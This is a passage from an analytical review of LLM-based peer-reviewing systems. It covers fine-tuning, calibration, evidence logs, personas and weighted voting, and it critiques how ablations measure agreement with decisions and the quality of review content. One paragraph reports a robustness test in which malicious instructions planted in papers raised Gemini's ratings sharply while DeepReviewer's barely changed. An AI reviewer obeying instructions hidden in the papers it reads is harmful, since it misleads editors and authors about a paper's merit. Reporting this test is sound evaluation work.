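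It is unclear whether fine-tuned models rank papers better than a good prompted model. DeepReviewer's correlations do not differ significantly from R1's, which were calculated from far fewer papers.

### How much of the gain is learning the score distribution

Fine-tuning clearly reduces leniency. By the same kind of estimate, prompted R1 accepted 82% of the 2025 papers, while the fine-tuned DeepReviewer accepted 28%, close to the conference's 31%. In a separate test, DeepReviewer gave an average score of 5.38, almost the same as the human average on the benchmark.

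Zhu and colleagues emphasize rating error, which on the 2025 papers was 44.8% lower for DeepReviewer than for the 70B CycleReviewer. We can estimate how much of that reduction a reviewer would achieve by giving every paper the average human rating. Its mean squared error would be V, the variance of the human ratings. A reviewer whose scores correlate with human ratings at c has a mean squared error of at least V(1 − c²). DeepReviewer's error of 1.34 and correlation of 0.40 therefore imply that V is at most about 1.60, if the ordinary correlation is close to the published rank correlation. For 2024 the limit is about 1.50.

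CycleReviewer's errors, between 2.43 and 2.89, are well above those limits. Giving every 2025 paper the average human score would have cut the 70B model's error by at least 34%, which is about three-quarters of the reduction DeepReviewer achieved. R1's error was 4.77, and giving every paper the average score would have achieved more than 90% of DeepReviewer's improvement over it. The training papers give a close estimate of that average, since their 2025 ratings averaged 5.13 and the test papers' averaged 5.18.

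DeepReviewer's remaining advantage over the constant guess is modest, with an error at most 16% lower in 2025 and at most 13% lower in 2024. A developer could also calibrate a prompted model without fine-tuning by fitting a straight line from its scores to human ratings on past papers. With R1's correlation of 0.32, this would reduce its error to about 1.43 or less, close to DeepReviewer's 1.34.

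Learning the distribution is still useful because a reviewer that accepts roughly the right share of papers can give verdicts directly, as DeepReviewer does with a fairly small model. But the learned acceptance rate can become outdated. The 70B CycleReviewer accepted 19% of papers in two consecutive years, while the acceptance rate of the test papers fell from 44% to 31%.

The same training may account for DeepReviewer's resistance to manipulation. When Zhu and colleagues inserted malicious instructions into papers, DeepReviewer's average rating rose from 5.38 to 5.69, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's rose from 4.23 to 8.49. They attribute DeepReviewer's smaller increase to its multi-stage reasoning. But a model that has learned to score nearly everything around 5 would also change its ratings little, even without reasoning in stages. Running the same attack on DeepReviewer's Fast mode,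 which skips the intermediate steps, would help separate the two explanations.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model shortcuts that prompting alone would not. For DeepReviewer, Zhu and colleagues used a paper's LaTeX source from a public preprint server when it was available and converted the PDF otherwise. If accepted papers more often have a public source, traces of the conversion could help a model predict the decision. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and DeepReviewer's accuracy is too low for the clue to have been perfect. Converting every paper from its PDF would rule out this shortcut.

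### Does a larger fine-tuned model do better?

The closest thing to a test of model size is a comparison of the two CycleReviewer models. Both were trained on ICLR 2024 reviews, and one has almost nine times as many parameters as the other. Their accuracies are within half a point of each other in both years. Zhu and colleagues also measured how well each model ranked papers on soundness, presentation, contribution and overall rating. This gives eight rank correlations per model over the two years, and the larger model's correlation was higher in four of the eight.

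One possible reason is that an 8-billion-parameter model can already learn most of what there is to learn about reviewers' preferences from about 4,000 papers. Noise in the human ratings would add to this by making subtle patterns hard to find in a small dataset. If either explanation is right, adding training papers should help more than adding parameters, which fits DeepReviewer's better results with 14 billion parameters and three times the data. But DeepReviewer also uses a different base model and kind of training text, so the additional data may not explain its better results.

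The 123-billion-parameter CycleReviewer reached 74% accuracy on ICLR 2024 papers, 11 points above the 70B version. Size alone is unlikely to explain this gap if going from 8 to 70 billion parameters gained nothing. The two figures come from different sets of test papers, and differences in base model or in how the teams ran the tests may matter more than size.

CycleReviewer may also have been trained on some of the 652 ICLR 2024 papers that Zhu and colleagues used for testing. If they drew those papers independently of the CycleReviewer split, most would have been in the training data. The 8B model ranked the 2024 papers no better than the 2025 ones, so any benefit from having seen them was small.

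### Separating the training from the base model

Measuring what fine-tuning contributes requires comparing the same model before and after training. The main comparisons above don't do this, because DeepReviewer's baselines don't include Phi-4 without fine-tuning and CycleReviewer's don't include Mistral-Large-2 without fine-tuning. We therefore can't tell how well either base model would have performed with a good prompt and a sensible threshold.

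*CycleResearcher* ablates training methods only for the model that writes papers. Leaving out reinforcement learning lowered the average score of the generated papers from 5.36 to 5.12, and training once instead of repeatedly lowered it to 5.21. Removing the negative log-likelihood loss, a term that keeps the model producing plausible text while it learns to earn higher scores, lowered it to 4.91 and caused repetition and serious errors. The same CycleReviewer model graded all the papers, so these results don't show how to train a reviewer.

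The effect of fine-tuning is also hard to isolate in other fine-tuned reviewers. *OpenReviewer* (2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences. It matched human reviews considerably better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave much more positive recommendations than people did. This leniency is consistent with the other results, but the models differ in much more than their training on reviews. *ReviewAgents* (2025) reports that its system outperformed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but the system combines fine-tuning with related papers and several reviewer roles, so its lead can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

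*ReviewRL* (2025) comes closer to isolating one training step. It trains a reviewer by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates reviews and is rewarded for the better ones. When its developers applied this directly to an untuned model, training collapsed and the ratings converged on about 6. They avoided the collapse by first fine-tuning the model on the ICLR 2024 part of DeepReviewer's data. They attribute the collapse to the untuned model's tendency to overrate papers, which left too little difference between the rewards for its reviews. A collapse to one middling score should also be expected whenever a reward depends heavily on closeness to human ratings, for the reason given above about alignment scores.

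*REMOR* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve a model's reviews rather than its decisions. It rewarded the model for reviews that scored well on a constructed measure of review quality and evaluated it on the same measure, so the results don't show whether the model would accept the right papers.

*PaperScorer* has the most informative ablations on training data because it measures how each change affects the accuracy of decisions. Its developers tried adding human reviews, statistics about the paper and explicit multi-step reasoning, combining the paper's text with images of its pages, and training only on papers whose ratings agreed with the decision. None of these changes helped consistently. Human reviews sometimes raised accuracy on ICLR 2025 papers but lowered it on 2026 papers, and the developers conclude that the language of reviews is more specific to a year than the content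 of papers is. Keeping only papers with matching ratings also helped on 2025 papers but not in the final setup, which targeted 2026 papers.

They eventually trained their models to predict the decision directly from the paper, without writing a review first. If that result holds up, the reviews that CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer learned to write may add little to the accuracy of their decisions. A test on Phi-4 could compare three versions trained on the same papers: one that gives only the decision, one that gives the decision and scores, and one that writes the full review first. Phi-4 without fine-tuning, with its threshold set on the training papers, would serve as the baseline.

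## Do the same components improve the content of reviews?

Some components clearly change what a review contains, and the language models that researchers use to grade reviews often prefer the result. For example, an agent that keeps a structured log of evidence writes reviews that tie their comments much more closely to specific parts of the paper. There is little evidence that such components also bring verdicts closer to human decisions. In the few comparisons that include both content and agreement, one sometimes improved while the other got worse.

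### Why agreement with decisions is a limited target

An automated reviewer can agree with a committee more often than two committees agree with each other, because committees make noisy decisions. Suppose each committee independently accepts 80% of the good papers and 20% of the bad ones. Two committees would both accept 64% of the good papers (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% of them. They would also agree on 68% of the bad papers. A perfect judge of quality would agree with either committee on 80% of all papers.

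Noise also shrinks the gain that an ablation measures. In this example, a reviewer that classifies a share q of papers correctly agrees with the committee on 0.2 + 0.6q of them. A component that raises q from 0.70 to 0.75 therefore raises agreement only from 62% to 65%. Detecting a gain of 3 points instead of 5 takes nearly three times as many papers.

Testing on more papers does not correct for a bias that the committees share. Suppose a quarter of the good papers are badly written, and committees accept only 40% of those but 93% of the other good papers. Suppose also that a quarter of the bad papers are very well written, and committees accept 60% of those but only 7% of the other bad papers. Committees still accept 80% of good papers and 20% of bad ones overall, and a perfect judge of quality still agrees with a committee on 80% of papers. A reviewer that rejects the badly written good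 papers and accepts the well-written bad ones is wrong about a quarter of all papers, yet it agrees with a committee on 85%. In an ablation scored against decisions, a component that caused these errors would appear to improve the reviewer.

A verdict also leaves out distinctions among accepted papers. The three models that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested separated accepted from rejected ICLR 2026 papers, but not orals from posters (p = 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.38 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview). Human reviewers rated orals higher, with a median of 6.5 compared with 5.33 for posters.

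The models may still be somewhat able to tell orals from posters. The published statistics imply 50 papers per category, and with that many, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference only if a model's AUC were at least about 0.66.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection that two reviews can reach the same verdict while naming entirely different problems, and authors need to know the problems. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found this kind of difference when they grouped the weaknesses listed in the ICLR 2026 reviews by theme. The models' reviews more often listed missing comparisons with baselines, while people's reviews more often listed computational cost.

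### Keeping a log of evidence

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) presents an agent that reads a paper piece by piece in about 20 steps, deciding after each step what to look at next. It records claims, questions and notes in a log, and marks each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log. In one example, the agent recorded a paper's claim that its method reconstructs a scene in under ten seconds. The agent searched for the hardware and timings behind the claim, found neither, marked the claim invalid and listed the omission as the first weakness in its review.

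The agent runs on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Fang and colleagues first trained it to imitate review sessions that a much larger model had reconstructed from human reviews, and then used reinforcement learning. They tested it on 1,000 ICLR 2026 papers. Three language models graded the reviews on these qualities:

- actionability, or whether authors can tell what to do
- grounding, or whether the review identifies the part of the paper and the problem with it
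- technical depth
- verifiability, or whether the review supports its criticisms

One of the three judges did not grade technical depth. The table gives the average grades on a scale from 0 to 1, along with score alignment, which measures how close the overall score is to the human average.

| Version | Actionability | Grounding | Technical depth | Verifiability | Score alignment | Valid reviews |
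|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| Free-form reasoning instead of the log | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 98.8% |
| Log, but a single pass | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 99.5% |
| Imitation training only | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 29.2% |
| No training | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 27.8% |

Replacing the log with free-form reasoning cut grounding from 0.64 to 0.26, the largest effect of either change to the agent's design. On the original five-point scale, grounding fell from roughly 3.6 to 2, and a score of 2 means the criticism is vague about both the location and the problem. With 1,000 papers, the choice of papers cannot explain a difference this large. However, the comparison seems to use one trained model per version, and training the same version twice can give different results.

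Some of the gain may come from the format. The agent's prompt requires it to cite concrete elements such as tables and equations in its log, and the grounding scale gives high grades for naming the relevant part of the paper, whether or not the criticism is right. Two human reviewers checked 120 points from the full agent's reviews and found that 98% followed from the log entries they cited. But 13% of the cited entries misrepresented the paper, sometimes because the agent had read a number from the wrong row or column of a table. About one point in six failed at least one of these checks. Fang and colleagues report no such audit of the version without the log, so we don't know whether the log makes criticisms more accurate.

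The agent was also trained for two of the four qualities in the test, because another language model rewarded it for grounding and technical depth during reinforcement learning. These rewards do not explain the whole result. Fang and colleagues trained their own version of ReviewRL on the same base model with the same rewards, and it reached only 0.51 on grounding.

The three judges' scores did not always agree. On verifiability, the full agent received 0.61 from DeepSeek-V4 flash, 0.42 from GPT-5.4 nano and 0.16 from RevUtil, a model that Gurevych and three other researchers fine-tuned on human ratings of reviews. RevUtil also scored the agent slightly below ReviewRL on verifiability, while the other two judges scored it above.

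Training had the largest effect, partly because it taught the small model to produce valid reviews. The average of all five measures rose from 0.13 without training to 0.57 for the full agent. Among valid reviews, it rose from 0.32 without training to 0.43 with imitation training alone and 0.58 for the full agent, so both training stages seem to have improved the content as well. The untrained model may have produced valid reviews mainly for easier papers, which would make this comparison less exact.

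### Equal computation and planted errors

The full agent uses about 135,000 tokens per paper, so Fang and colleagues also let other systems use roughly as many. They ran the systems that normally use fewer tokens several times on each paper and kept the best result.

| System | Reviews per paper | Average of the five measures |
|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer, 8B model | 1 | 0.57 |
| AgentReview, 397B model | Best of 6 | 0.50 |
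| AI Scientist reviewer, 397B model | Best of 2 | 0.48 |
| DeepReview, 8B model | Best of 2 | 0.40 |

This is a demanding test for ProReviewer, because keeping the best of several reviews favors the other systems and a token from the 397-billion-parameter model takes far more computation than one from ProReviewer. But it compares whole systems, not components. It leaves out the single-pass version of ProReviewer, which presumably uses far fewer tokens than the full agent. The single-pass version's lower grades could therefore come from reading less overall, not from being unable to choose what to read next. Running it several times within the same budget would help separate these explanations.

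Planted errors give a more objective measure of content, because the experimenters know what a good review should find. Fang and colleagues used three altered versions of each of 115 papers, with one logical error in each version. ProReviewer identified 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the AI Scientist reviewer on the much larger model and 17% for Fang and colleagues' version of ReviewRL. A language model judged whether each review had identified the error, and it agreed fairly well with people on a sample of 50 judgments.

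Fang and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which the agent had missed an error planted in a paper's conclusions. In 22 of them, the inconsistency appeared in the log but not in the final review. If the same share of all missed conclusion errors appeared in the log, reporting those errors would raise the detection rate for this type from 27% to about 59%. Improving how the agent chooses what to report might therefore help more than having it read further.

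### Literature search and reviewer roles

*ReviewerToo* reports both the quality of reviews and the accuracy of decisions, with and without a literature search. A language model judged quality by comparing pairs of reviews on depth, actionability, balance, clarity and helpfulness, and the developers converted the results into Elo ratings. Every version below had the conference's guidelines but no rebuttal.

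| Persona | Elo, no search | Elo, with search | F1, no search | F1, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 1422 | 1463 | 0.699 | 0.719 |
| Pedagogical | 1256 | 1216 | 0.705 | 0.682 |
| Empiricist | 1427 | 1558 | 0.648 | 0.707 |

The search raised the quality ratings of two personas and lowered that of the third. The empiricist gained most, enough that the judge would be expected to prefer the version with the search in about 68% of comparisons. The version rated 1332, mentioned earlier, used the search but also read a rebuttal, so its rating does not measure the search's effect. The empiricist scored 1502 with neither guidelines nor a search, so much of the search's apparent benefit only offsets a loss from adding the guidelines.

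This ablation cannot settle whether better content and better decisions go together, because Elo and F1 do not look like independent measurements. They rise and fall together in the table, which would suggest that the search affects both content and decisions if the two were measured separately. But within each persona, Elo is almost exactly a fixed multiple of F1, about 2,030 for the theorist, 1,780 for the pedagogical persona and 2,200 for the empiricist. This holds for 13 of the 15 versions in the full ablation. Ratings from separate comparisons of the review text would not normally follow decision scores so closely.

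Across personas, however, higher ratings did not always come with more accurate decisions. The empiricist's Elo rating was 422 points above that of the default reviewer, which has no special role. That gap implies that the judge would prefer the empiricist's reviews 92% of the time, yet its decisions were 3 points less accurate. Human reviewers made much more accurate decisions but had an average Elo of only 540. Their accuracy is inflated, as noted earlier, and a language-model judge may prefer the way language models write. Still, giving a reviewer a role seems able to improve the rated content of its reviews without making its decisions more accurate.

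### Discussion and weighted votes

Another way to judge a review is by its effect on the paper. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discuss More, Comment Less*, tested this with RoundtableReview, a system in which six reviewer roles run on the same model. Each role writes up to three comments, the roles criticize one another's comments, and each role then revises or withdraws its own. The roles cast weighted votes on the remaining comments, and a chair merges those that pass into a report.

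Two automated writing systems, PaperOrchestra and ARIS, each wrote 40 papers and revised them using the reviews. Three language-model judges compared every revised paper with its first draft. The table shows the average share of papers whose revision the judges preferred overall, and the average number of comments per review.

| Version | Revision preferred, PaperOrchestra | Revision preferred, ARIS | Comments, PaperOrchestra | Comments, ARIS |
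|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.3% | 95.8% | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| No discussion | 83.3% | 92.5% | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Equal votes | 53.3% | 97.5% | 3.6 | 5.7 |

Removing the discussion lowered the share by 5 points with PaperOrchestra and 3 points with ARIS. Each drop amounts to at most two papers out of 40 and could easily be due to chance.

The effect of weighted voting depended on the writing system. With PaperOrchestra, giving every role an equal vote lowered the share by 35 percentage points, or 14 papers, too many to attribute to chance. With ARIS, the same change raised the share slightly. When the judges compared the ARIS revisions directly on scientific depth, they preferred the equal-vote version for 60% to 73% of papers and the full system's version for 3% to 8%. Zhou and colleagues call the loss from removing the weights modest and the benefit of weighting consistent, but these figures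 support neither description.

The number of comments may explain the reversal. Equal voting left fewer comments than the full system for PaperOrchestra but more for ARIS, and in both cases the version with more comments led to better revisions. This is some evidence against the argument in the paper's title, although the full system did well against two other reviewers that made three to four times as many comments. Comparing the two versions with the same number of comments would show whether the weights select better comments.

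The experiment did not have the writing systems revise their papers without a review, so some of the preference for the second draft may come from having another try. People judged only the comparisons with other review systems, on six papers, and they agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.087, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### What experts think of individual criticisms

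The most thorough human evidence on content comes from Kim and colleagues, who recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and others from agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The study shows that one can measure a review's content without using its verdict, but it is not an ablation because the researchers did not add or remove components.

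On average, 60.0% of the GPT-5.2 agent's criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper (p = 0.009). The agent led because it raised more significant problems and supported them better. Its criticisms were correct less often (86.2% compared with 92.3%).

These percentages depend on how selective each reviewer was. The agents could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged about nine. In total, the best human reviewers made 544 criticisms that passed all three tests and the GPT-5.2 agent made 259, counting a criticism twice if two scientists rated it. Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the agents, but by making them leave out minor points it could also act like a decision threshold, raising the share of good criticisms without improving the agents' judgement.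 Asking the same agent for five criticisms and then for ten would measure this effect.

Expert ratings are noisy too. Two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time, but because most criticisms were correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. They agreed 60% of the time when rating significance on a three-level scale.

The study also gives a reason to combine reviews even if doing so barely changes the verdict. A single agent raised 27% of the criticisms that human reviewers made, and the three agents together raised 46%. If the agents' coverage were independent, the three would have reached about 61%. They fell short partly because they repeated one another, making similar criticisms in 21% of cross-reviewer pairs, compared with 3% for pairs of people. Merging reviews from several models therefore gives authors more valid points but also more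 incorrect ones, since experts judged 14% to 18% of each agent's criticisms incorrect.

### Do gains in content carry over to verdicts?

A component that helps a reviewer find flaws does not necessarily help it decide whether to accept a paper. Nearly every paper has flaws, and the reviewer must weigh them against the paper's contribution and the conference's standard. A reviewer that gets better at finding flaws could reject more good papers if its threshold stays the same.

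In the ProReviewer ablation, the log and the step-by-step reading improved both the content of reviews and score alignment, but the gain in alignment may not mean better agreement with human decisions. Without the log, alignment was 0.59, which means that scores were off by an average of 3.7 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Guessing the average human score for every paper would be off by only about 1 point, if ICLR 2026 ratings vary about as much as those from 2025. The version without the log must therefore have had a serious problem using the scale, and the full agent's 0.88 is no better than the constant guess. Neither figure shows how well the agent ranks papers, and Fang and colleagues report no accept-or-reject verdicts.

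Content and score alignment diverged when ProReviewer's method was used as a prompt for Qwen3.5-397B, without further training. The content column below shows the mean of the four content grades.

| System on the same base model | Content | Score alignment |
|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| TreeReview | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| AI Scientist reviewer | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| AgentReview | 0.36 | 0.78 |

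ProReviewer's reviews had the best content, but its scores were furthest from the human ones. The AI Scientist reviewer came closest to the human scores but tied for the lowest content grade. Choosing a system by its closeness to human scores can therefore mean choosing one with weaker reviews. This result doesn't show that better content makes judgement worse, because ProReviewer's scores may have been consistently too high or too low, which a developer could correct without changing the reviews.

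The two published sets of ablations on the AI Scientist's components measured only decisions. Self-reflection and example reviews could improve the text of a review without changing its verdict, and those tests would not have detected it. If the developers saved the reviews, experts could rate the criticisms from each version without knowing which version produced them. Adding papers with planted errors would show whether self-reflection helps the reviewer find real mistakes or only makes its reviews more polished.
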